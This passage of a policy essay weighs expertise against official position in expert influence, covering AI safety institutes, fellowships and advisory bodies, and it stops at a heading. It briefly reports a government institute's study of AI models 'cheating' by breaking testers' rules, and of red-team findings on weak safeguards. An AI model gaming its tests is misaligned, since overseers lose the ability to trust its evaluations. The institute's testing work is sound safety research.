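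The cities adopted the new wording after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those that had no effect or did harm. They adopted changes with larger effects somewhat more often, but chance could explain this. They did not adopt two letters that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

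Whether a city already sent the letter made far more difference. Cities kept the new version 67% of the time when the trial only changed the wording of an existing letter, but 12% of the time when it introduced a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia, since staff already send existing letters, while a new one needs staff time and money in the budget. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the session had more effect in towns that already wrote to taxpayers.

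Neither claim easily explains this result. The cities had good local evidence, and 14 of the 15 staff who mentioned the findings years later remembered them correctly. Staff who knew the evidence also held government posts. When asked what would most help them adopt successful letters, city employees chose having decision makers make it a priority, and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. A post that carries no power over budgets and staff time seems to be of limited use to an expert.

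The evidence weakly suggests that the people mattered too. Cities adopted 33% of the changes when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and 19% when all of those staff had left. If staff made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in eight. Departments that keep their staff may also be better run in other ways.

### Emails and briefings for state legislators

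Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, compared expert information with storytelling on AI policy. With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators' offices. Some offices received expert information, others received a story, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. According to The Living Library, one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers recorded who clicked a link for more material, signed up for an online seminar, or attended it.

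Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, 6.4% would have engaged with expert information and 6.7% with stories. The difference was too small to show that stories work better than expert information. Legislators in states with less experience of AI engaged more with both, which fits Haas's expectation that people look for advice on what they don't understand.

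The experiment shows that an outsider can get attention for a technical subject, and that facts do this no better than a good anecdote. It can't show whether an official sender would have done better, because all the emails came from the same think tank. Clicking on a link is also a much smaller step than voting for a bill.

Adam Zelizer's experiment came closer to votes, and he worked from inside a legislature. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he spent two years in a southern US state working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a common interest. He briefed about 75 legislators on four bills each, picked at random from 16, and found that the information could influence them. But he had the caucus's backing, and no outsider gave the same briefings for comparison. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) suggests that people already in government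 may be the most influential carriers of research because they have relationships and routine access, but Zelizer's design could not test this hypothesis.

### What lobbyists lose when their senator leaves

Lobbyists offer a natural experiment on the value of contacts. Many of them used to work for a member of Congress, and US law requires lobbying firms to report what clients pay them. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen used these reports to follow lobbyists who had worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24% on average. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

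A lobbyist knows just as much about tax law after a senator retires, so lost knowledge can't explain the 24% fall in revenue. Clients had apparently been paying for the connection to the senator. The remaining 76% can't be attributed to expertise alone, because it also reflects the lobbyist's other contacts, reputation and skill at the job.

Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi compared contacts with expertise more directly in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). They treated lobbyists as connected to the politicians whose campaigns they donated to, and looked at what happened when those politicians changed committees. The lobbyists tended to follow their politicians to the new subject. A lobbyist who sells knowledge of health policy would be expected to stay with health when a congressman moves from health to defence.

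Knowledge had some value too. The researchers found that even politicians of the opposite party listened to one group of specialists, which is hard to explain by friendship or party loyalty. But the financial reward for connections was more consistent than for expertise.

These studies are only weak evidence about expert advice. Lobbyists argue for whatever the client wants and can find a new argument if the evidence for the old one fails, so they meet neither Christensen's condition of autonomy nor Haas's withdrawal test. The studies also measure what clients pay, and clients may pay for a famous name that changes no votes. Finally, much lobbying is about who gets a tax break, which politicians can decide with little scientific advice.

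A connection can also help knowledge reach politicians. A senator who has worked with someone for six years knows whether that person exaggerates, and so whether to trust their figures without checking them. People who pay for a connection may therefore be paying partly for credibility. This probably applies to scientists as well, because few politicians can judge a technical paper.

### The ozone treaty

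Haas's strongest example of embedded experts' influence is the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

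In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, his second article in the 1992 special issue, Haas attributed much of this to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and officials who accepted their analysis. The officials worked at the UN Environment Programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department, where they could commission studies, brief negotiators and draft proposals.

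His evidence includes a comparison of countries. The community was well placed in the American government, which pressed for deep cuts. It was weak in Britain and France, which resisted deep cuts and stayed close to their chemical companies. All three governments could read the same scientific journals, so published knowledge alone can't explain why they differed.

But the countries also differed in other ways that matter. American firms had already lost most of the spray can market and feared that Congress or the courts would impose further limits on them alone, so they had a reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules. British and French producers still sold large amounts of CFCs for sprays and export. American voters' concern about the environment may explain both why the EPA employed such people and why the government wanted a treaty.

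Later events weaken the comparison further. Margaret Thatcher's government changed its position and hosted an international conference on saving the ozone layer in March 1989. By then, measurements over Antarctica had linked the ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Britain seems to have changed its position because the evidence improved and the cost of acting on it fell. Embedded experts may have had more influence on which governments acted first than on which acted at all.

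Karen Litfin offered a rival reading in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), arguing that the science in 1987 did not point to a single policy. The atmospheric models predicted fairly modest ozone losses, nobody had yet proved what caused the Antarctic hole, and the negotiators agreed to leave the hole out of their formal discussions. Most of the scientists also avoided recommending particular cuts. "Knowledge brokers", many of them mid-level EPA officials, turned the scientists' findings into a case for action.

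The brokers' main contribution was to shift the debate from forecasts of ozone loss to how much chlorine would build up in the atmosphere. The ozone forecasts depended on models that scientists kept revising, and opponents could cite each revision as a reason to wait. The chlorine calculation needed fewer disputed assumptions, and it made delay look dangerous because CFCs last for decades. Even if emissions were frozen, chlorine would keep rising, and only deep cuts could stop it.

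Litfin's reading gives official position an even larger role than Haas's does, because officials decided which facts the negotiators would argue about. It also makes the scientists' knowledge look less decisive, since other governments used the same findings to argue for caution. However, the brokers could not have made their case without Molina and Rowland's chemistry or knowing how long CFCs last. The ozone case therefore fits neither the simple claim that position matters more nor the claim that expertise does. Outsiders discovered the problem and alarmed the public, and officials who understood the discovery turned it into a proposal other governments could sign.

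### Hungary's health assessors

Experts can also hold official posts and change little. Hungary pioneered health technology assessment in Central and Eastern Europe and gave a government department the legal task of assessing treatments. *When health technology assessment is confidential and experts have no power* (Csanádi, Löblová and colleagues, 2018) reports on interviews with 26 people from the public and private sectors about what the department achieved.

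The department did what the law required, but interviewees thought that policymakers and the payer, the body that funds treatments, limited its influence on which treatments patients could get. The department also lacked capacity, published little of its reasoning and had limited contact with outsiders. Some interviewees doubted that the process was worth its cost.

The assessors could only advise, and secrecy probably weakened their influence further. When outsiders can't read the experts' assessment, a decision maker can ignore it without having to explain why to patients or journalists.

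The evidence is people's impressions, and experts who lose an argument may underestimate the effect of making it. For instance, some companies might have held back weak applications because they knew the department would examine them, and interviews would easily miss that. Csanádi and colleagues also found that the department helped Hungary build wider, lasting capacity for this kind of assessment. Löblová's comparison of Poland with the Czech Republic showed that getting an agency kept Poland's expert community alive, but Hungary's case shows that such a community can survive without having much influence over decisions.

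### Why high agreement can mislead

Advisory bodies often point to how frequently governments follow their advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a good test case because its outside panels vote in public on whether a drug is safe and effective before the agency decides. Audrey Zhang and colleagues reported in 2019 that the agency had agreed with its panels 78% of the time between 2008 and 2015. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues (2023) found that its actions matched 88% of the panels' votes between 2010 and 2021.

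Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the panel and the agency each favour approval 70% of the time and decide independently. Both will approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of drugs and both will reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they will agree on 58% even though the panel has no influence on the agency.

Agreement of 88% is well above 58%, but it may not come from influence, because the panel and the agency look at the same clinical trials. Suppose the right answer is obvious for 80% of drugs, so both always get those right, and each decides the rest by its own coin toss. They will agree on all the obvious cases and about half of the others, or 90% in total, even though neither has influenced the other.

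The panel's influence is easier to judge when it votes no, because the agency can approve the drug anyway. Daval and colleagues found that the agency approved 97% of the new drugs that panels supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although no member of its panel had voted to accept the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Three members resigned in protest.

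The agency's staff publish their own assessment before each panel meets, which gives some evidence of what the agency would have done without the panel. If the staff lean towards approval but the agency rejects the drug after the panel votes no, the panel may well have changed the result. If the staff already had doubts, a rejection after a no vote is much weaker evidence of the panel's influence.

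### The swap test

The clearest way to compare position with expertise would be to observe an expert in and out of a post, and then a non-expert in the same post.

Suppose Dr Marsh wants companies to report security breaches within three days, but the ministry would choose thirty days if left alone. Mr Cole, a capable administrator, wants the same limit as Dr Marsh but knows little about AI. The table gives invented results for four versions of events.

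| | Without a post | In charge of drafting the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Marsh | 25 days | 10 days |
| Mr Cole | 30 days | 22 days |

With these numbers, the post is worth 15 days to Marsh and 8 days to Cole. Marsh's expertise is worth 5 days outside government and 12 inside it. The post and the expertise make each other more useful, perhaps because Marsh can answer the companies' technical objections and her post obliges them to listen.

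Other results would support the simpler claims. If expertise persuades regardless of position, Marsh should get about the same limit with or without the post. If expertise matters only through posts, she should get thirty days from outside, as Cole does, and do better than him only once she is in charge. If only the post matters, Cole would also get the limit down to ten days if he held it.

The comparison is fair only if Cole wants the same rule as Marsh. But a government that replaces a scientist with a non-expert often wants a different policy. If a president puts an industry lawyer in charge of an environment agency and its rules weaken, the lawyer's aims may explain the change better than any lack of scientific knowledge. The most useful cases are those in which an official is replaced for reasons unrelated to policy, such as illness or a fixed retirement age.

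The lobbying study comes close to one half of the test. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist loses a connection but keeps their knowledge, although the connection was a contact and not an official post. The American city trials also come close, because some staff left and took their knowledge of the trial with them, but the cities lost the expertise and the contact at the same time.

Comparing an expert's influence in a government post with her influence after leaving it can mislead, because she may keep the contacts and trust she gained there. Her record before she first entered government is a better guide to how much influence her expertise gives her without a post, though she may also have known less then.

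## AI safety experts in government posts

An official can agree with an outside expert's report on security breaches and still do nothing. An expert who works in the ministry can see the companies' confidential records and learn about breaches they never announced. She can write the first draft of the rule, so that everyone else has to argue for changes to her text. She can hire engineers who understand the subject and pay a university to study what they don't know. She can also object to last-minute changes before the bill goes to parliament, such as replacing a deadline of "three days" with "a reasonable period".

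AI safety experts have held posts with each of these powers, though seldom with all of them, and none of the powers includes the authority to decide. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* points out that the institutes Britain, the United States and Japan founded in 2023 and 2024 had no authority to regulate. Even their most senior researchers relied on a company or a minister to act on their findings.

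### What the British institute can do

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of Ian Hogarth's taskforce, can examine unreleased models, hire people and spend money. The institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. If all of them qualify as safety researchers, they made up about a sixth of the 600 counted in the field that year. The institute has far more money than its American counterpart and uses some of it to fund outside researchers. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund to which companies and charities also contributed.

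In 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, and joined the American institute in testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. More recently it has studied what it calls cheating, when a model strays outside its task or breaks the testers' rules. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports the institute's warning that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging.

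The institute can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, writes that soon after Labour's 2024 election victory, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the big technology companies that an AI bill would turn the institute into an "arm's length government body". Two years later, the institute still relied on voluntary agreements with the companies to see models early.

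That consent depended partly on the US government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute disclosed in a letter that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, though ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

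### Whose decisions the British findings changed

The clearest effects are inside the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic published a similar account that month, saying that one discovery had led it to restructure its safeguards.

The post probably did help, because the companies had shown the government's testers unreleased versions of their safeguards, which few outsiders get to see. But both companies had an interest in looking cooperative, and other testers might have found the same weaknesses. The companies also fixed faults in their own products, which they had good reason to do once they knew about them. The institute's influence would face a harder test if its findings called for a company to give up a profitable release.

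Its effect on British policy is less certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan wants the institute to help work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. He also plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. Safety researchers used that phrase for years before ministers did, so the institute may well have supplied the idea.

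However, the summer's break-ins alone could explain why ministers acted, and the ministers haven't promised much. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society. She found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Mandatory incident reporting was only under consideration, and it might apply to the organisations that AI agents attack rather than to the companies that make the agents.

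### Paul Christiano and Rob Reich

The American institute started later and with far fewer resources. Vice President Harris announced it in November 2023, and Elizabeth Kelly moved from the White House to run it in February 2024. In April the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

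Few people had stronger credentials in AI safety than Paul Christiano, but his appointment to the US AI Safety Institute reportedly met internal opposition. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for precise measurement. A month before the appointment, VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over it because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, appointed him anyway.

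Christiano's career is unusually close to the first half of the swap test, because he did similar work with and without a post. In early 2023 a team at his non-profit tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, so he didn't need a government job to get a confidential model examined. In government he could test models under formal agreements, whereas without them a company could decide each time whether to invite him. He could also draw on other agencies' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and report in the name of the United States.

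Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, joined on the same day as a senior adviser. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) described an office of 20 to 25 people that Congress had never authorised or funded, so the department paid for it with what he called "couch change". He joked that one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Stanford paid him under a law that lets universities and some other outside bodies lend people to federal agencies.

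According to Reich, Christiano was responsible for developing the tests and for the detailed agreements with companies about access and confidentiality. In November 2024, the institute also helped launch an international network of similar bodies, which had ten government members. Reich worried that the public would mistake the tests for a safety certificate, when they covered only a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

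He thought that the companies had been easy to persuade, because they could say that an outsider was checking their work and might look less careless in court if something went wrong. This weakens the case for the experts' influence, since companies with such good reasons to accept testing might have arranged it without them. It also helps explain why the arrangement lasted. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Reich knew of no company that had withdrawn, and most of the staff hired by the Biden administration were still there.

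### How the American institute lost its footing

Reich thought the institute had survived because it concentrated on national security threats, which a Republican administration could care about as much as a Democratic one. He believed people in AI safety had earlier made the same adjustment to win over officials. They stopped talking about extinction and started showing officials how a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

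In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in government. The center continued to test AI models. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

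In April 2026, the administration hired Collin Burns as the centre's director and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had relevant expertise as an alignment researcher, but he lost the post because of his former employer. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, replaced him and left after three months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

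Meanwhile, other parts of government were making the important decisions. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that in June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds for nearly three weeks, until Lutnick lifted the restrictions. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for reporting software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The scheme included the Commerce Department as a named participant but left out CAISI, although testing models for hacking ability was one of the centre's main jobs.

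By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

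Such a move could make the officials more influential. Tantum Collins, who worked on national security in the White House science office, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*, that his office tended to work on long-term plans. He said the National Security Council was closer to senior leaders and had more immediate effect, but spent more time reacting to events.

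Experts may lose some independence when they report to political leaders. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November Associated Press story in La Nación, reports that critics fear officials could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped the change would bring the centre attention and money. The centre had already stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress started asking why. This secrecy makes its experts easier to ignore, as with Hungary's health assessors.

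Cairncross, one of the centre's two White House overseers, then lost his own job. He was a longtime Republican Party official whose lack of cybersecurity experience had troubled senators at his confirmation. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quotes an unnamed person as saying that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials. His chosen successor, Kirsten Davies, had run cybersecurity at large companies. Expertise evidently mattered to some degree by then, although the White House was also under pressure to replace someone after a run of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies.

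### Why the British institute fared better

Neither institute is protected by its own statute, so legal status can't explain the difference. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has called on Congress to make the American centre a permanent part of NIST. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but wouldn't stop a president from firing its director or ignoring its advice.

Money and political sponsorship explain more. A prime minister created the British institute, gave it enough funding to hire established researchers, and treated it as a national achievement. The American institute depended on spare money in a department whose leaders changed after a year. It also competed with large intelligence agencies, national laboratories and several White House offices that had a claim to AI policy, while British ministers had fewer other sources of advice.

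Britain's institute also had more political support. Labour ministers already liked it when they took office, and they changed its purpose only moderately. In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name, a team on criminal misuse and closer ties with defence and intelligence bodies. It also said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although at its launch the institute had promised to explore everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. Kyle insisted that its work wouldn't change, and Reich saw little more than a difference in branding, but the new remit excluded research on discrimination.

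The British institute has not yet faced a hostile government. The American one came under a president who had promised to cancel the order it was helping to carry out. Several people from Biden's AI team, including Kelly, had gone on to Anthropic, which made it easier for Trump's officials to see safety experts as allies of a company they distrusted. The British institute has also had losses. Leung has given up her full-time job, and Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, now leads Resolution. The institute has money to replace them if ministers still want it to.

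### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Congress has had little technical advice of its own since 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. Fellowship programmes partly fill the gap. TechCongress, which placed its first fellows in 2016, sends technologists to work for members and committees, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, places people with knowledge of AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

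The programmes select applicants, teach them how government works and introduce them to possible hosts. An office interviews the candidates it likes and directs the work of any it takes on. The programme pays the salary or stipend, so the office gets a specialist without paying for one. Foundations have supplied most of TechCongress's money, while Horizon relied heavily in its early years on Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

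A fellow can draft questions for a hearing, write an amendment or explain to a senator why a company's argument is wrong, but can't vote, spend public money or set the senator's priorities. Still, most congressional offices have only a handful of people to cover every subject, so a fellow who understands AI may write nearly everything the office produces on it.

Some fellows stay on after their fellowships, including Christopher Soghoian, a privacy specialist who came to Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress and remained as an adviser. Wyden later became one of the most persistent critics of weak government cybersecurity, but he had been a prominent critic of surveillance long before Soghoian arrived. A fellow's effect is hard to measure because offices that want a specialist in a subject usually care about it already.

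Horizon and TechCongress can count placements and list what former fellows do now, but these records show access and careers rather than influence. More offices may want fellows than the programmes can supply. If so, a programme could choose among equally suitable offices by lottery, and researchers could compare what the offices with and without fellows did over the next two years. With perhaps twenty offices in each group, the comparison could detect only a large effect, but it would still be better evidence of influence than a list of successful alumni.

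### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention from existing harms to speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that the fellows would favour strict licensing, which only large AI companies could afford. Open Philanthropy had ties to some of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

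Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that the host offices, not the donors, directed the fellows' work. This answers the charge that donors give orders, but donors can also have influence without giving orders, by funding a programme that selects people who share their priorities. If most applicants come from the AI safety community, the fellows will tend to share that community's priorities, and an office can choose only from the candidates it is offered.

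Two months later *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has run congressional fellowships since 1973. Private payment for congressional staff is therefore an old practice that companies also use, which makes the AI safety donors less unusual but does not settle whether the practice is good.

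The same month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside groups through the new institute. They complained that AI safety research often cited itself and lacked the quality that comes from outside criticism. Navaie's later finding that few alignment papers cite independent tests suggests their complaint had some merit. In 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, took up the complaint about networks and accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would suit it.

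Voters have some control over fellows, because they can vote out the member who hosts one, and the member can dismiss the fellow. They can't use this control well without knowing who pays the fellows, so the argument for prominent disclosure is stronger than the argument for a ban. Under a ban, many offices would have to rely on lobbyists for technical explanations, who are also paid by outside parties.

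*Politico* showed who funded the fellows and where they worked, but not that any of them had changed a law. The legislative record doesn't suggest that they took control of AI policy. WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Congress still hadn't passed a law broadly regulating AI, three years after the fellows were said to be steering it towards one. They may have had more influence on smaller provisions, or in the offices of members who were outvoted.

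### Chinese scientists and the state

In China it is harder to distinguish experts inside government from those outside it, because most senior scientists work for state universities or laboratories. Some are closer to the leadership than others. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has also served on it. Andrew Yao, one of the country's most celebrated computer scientists, received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping in 2024. That year Yao and Xue joined Bengio in a *Science* article warning that humans could lose control of advanced AI.

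A few scientists get to address China's leaders directly. The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Communist Party officials, invites experts to lecture at its study sessions. Gao Wen lectured on AI in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in April 2025. After Zheng's lecture, Xi called for systems to monitor AI's risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. But the party had already called for supervision of AI safety the year before, and its officials choose both the topic and the speaker.

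The expert committee published principles for AI governance in 2019, including that systems should be safe and controllable, and a code of ethics in 2021. Neither was legally binding. China's 2023 rules on chatbots are binding, and they require companies to assess the security of their services and to uphold "core socialist values". The security assessments resemble what safety experts want, but officials who worry about political speech had their own reasons to require them.

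Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced the origins of several of these rules and found that scholars and companies mostly shaped the details. The internet company Tencent, for example, promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for the technology behind deepfakes, and regulators adopted it. Experts in China seem to have room to define a problem once the party has decided that the problem exists.

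China has also been slow to build an equivalent of the British institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* found that the Chinese AI Safety Network had little government involvement in 2024. The network's listed projects might have gone ahead without it. In early 2025, several leading universities and laboratories formed another association to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes. This gives Chinese researchers a way to speak to foreign governments, but it doesn't by itself give them power over their own government.

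### Does rivalry between the great powers explain the limits?

Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, argues that competition between the two countries limited what the AI safety community could achieve, and that a lack of standing was never its main problem. In his view, the community had many of the attributes of an epistemic community in both countries. American interest in regulation under Biden gave way to political division and a drive to deploy AI for strategic advantage. Chinese leaders supported ethical principles and brought experts into official bodies, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

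Much of what has happened since fits his argument, including Trump's priorities and the reported attempt to keep new models even from British testers. In 2026 CAISI published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so rivalry with China influenced what the experts worked on.

But rivalry with China was already intense when the experts had more influence. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a year before Biden signed his AI order and both countries signed the Bletchley declaration. Rivalry alone therefore can't explain why the experts later lost influence. The 2024 election explains the American reversal more directly. Britain, which isn't competing with China for leadership in AI, also declined to regulate, mainly because its ministers wanted investment.

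Rivalry can even help experts. American and Soviet leaders signed the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles during the Cold War because both feared unrestrained competition. Collins observed that many AI safety concerns, such as engineered diseases and cyberattacks, fit existing national security priorities. He suggested presenting leadership in AI safety as a source of national prestige, since many officials think in terms of competition with China.

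Kalish is therefore more convincing about which of the experts' ideas governments keep than about whether the experts have influence. Washington kept tests for weapons and hacking, as did the British institute, which dropped its work on bias. Limits on how fast companies may develop AI would do the most to give up a country's lead, and they have made the least progress. Kalish also assumes that the safety community was strong enough to succeed in calmer conditions, which is doubtful given its disagreements over evidence and policy.

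### Power and survival

| Post | Formal power | Documented effect | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the British institute | Test models by agreement, hire, fund research | Companies repaired safeguards | Labour kept the institute and narrowed its remit |
| Researchers at the American institute | Test models by agreement | Companies repaired security flaws | Trump's officials kept the tests, but the centre lost directors and stopped publishing |
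| Biden's White House AI advisers | Draft orders for the president | The 2023 executive order | They left, and Trump revoked the order on his first day |
| Congressional fellows | Draft and advise for one office | Little that anyone can attribute to them | They depend on the member and the funder |
| Chinese expert committee members | Advise ministries | Published principles and a code of ethics | The ruling party hasn't changed |

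The advisers who worked closest to a leader produced the most ambitious policy, but it was also the first to be dropped. Reich names Ben Buchanan, who advised from inside the White House, as one of the chief architects of Biden's order. The testers in the Commerce Department had less power, but their agreements with companies lasted beyond the administration that made them, probably because the companies wanted them too. With so few cases, this pattern may be a coincidence. If it isn't, moving CAISSI's senior officials into the White House could give them more influence while Trump is president but also make it easier for his successor to remove them.

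## AI safety experts on advisory bodies

Advisers can't sign laws or fine companies, so their influence depends on what other people do with their advice. Governments have put several of the best-known AI safety experts on advisory bodies. Yoshua Bengio, for example, has chaired the International AI Safety Report, led one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code for AI companies, and co-chaired a United Nations panel.

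### What should make an advisory body influential

An advisory body's influence probably depends on who appoints it, whether anyone must respond to it, whether its advice bears on a pending decision, and whether its members have conflicting interests.

A leader who appoints her own advisers can choose people who already agree with her, but their advice is harder to disown because she vouched for them. A panel that many governments appoint together is harder to pack with allies, but no single government has to treat the panel's conclusions as its own.

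Advice is more awkward to ignore when someone must respond to it. British ministers, for example, must answer the annual progress reports of the independent Climate Change Committee, so they can reject a recommendation only in public. Hungary's health assessors did not have this advantage, because few outsiders ever saw their advice.

Advice on a pending decision reaches people who are about to make it, as when a drug regulator's advisory committee votes shortly before the regulator decides. A general report on the state of the science goes unused until somebody needs it.

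Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid on AI panels that want inside knowledge from AI companies, and these conflicts give others a reason to discount any advice that suits the industry. The report that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned from the President's science advisers will have this problem.

| Body | Appointed by | Duty to respond | Pending decision | Company ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
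| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate reviewers | None | None | Companies comment on drafts |
| EU code chairs | The EU's AI Office | The Commission had to assess the code | Yes | Companies negotiated with the chairs |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The Commission may act on an alert | Only when it raises an alert | Members must be independent of AI providers |
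| US Homeland Security board | Secretary of Homeland Security | None | None | Company heads held most seats |
| UN panel | General Assembly | None | None | Members serve in a personal capacity |
| California working group | The governor | None | Yes, on a new AI bill | Academics led it, one with her own AI company |

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared account of the science, and Bengio's team has now published two full editions. More than 30 people wrote the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then commented on it, as did companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept. This gives them more freedom than the UN's climate scientists, because governments approve the summary of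 each major climate report line by line.

The United States is not among the nominating countries listed in the 2026 edition, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat.

The report covers what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how companies and governments might manage those risks, but it makes no policy recommendations. Its influence is hard to trace because it contains no proposals for governments to adopt or reject.

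The report's most traceable contribution is what it calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quoted the first edition's account of this dilemma on its opening page, in answer to critics who thought the evidence was too weak to justify regulation. The UN panel later used the term too, citing the report as its source.

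This shows that legislators' staff read the report and found it useful. But they can't tell from the dilemma which mistake would be worse. The same committee, which favoured regulation, thought California's governor had been responding to the dilemma when he vetoed an earlier bill. Because the dilemma can be used to justify both a law and a veto, it has probably changed how people argue more than what they decide.

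Ministers' praise is even weaker evidence. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called the second edition "an essential tool" in his foreword, but the institute that helps run the report is part of his department.

### The UN panel

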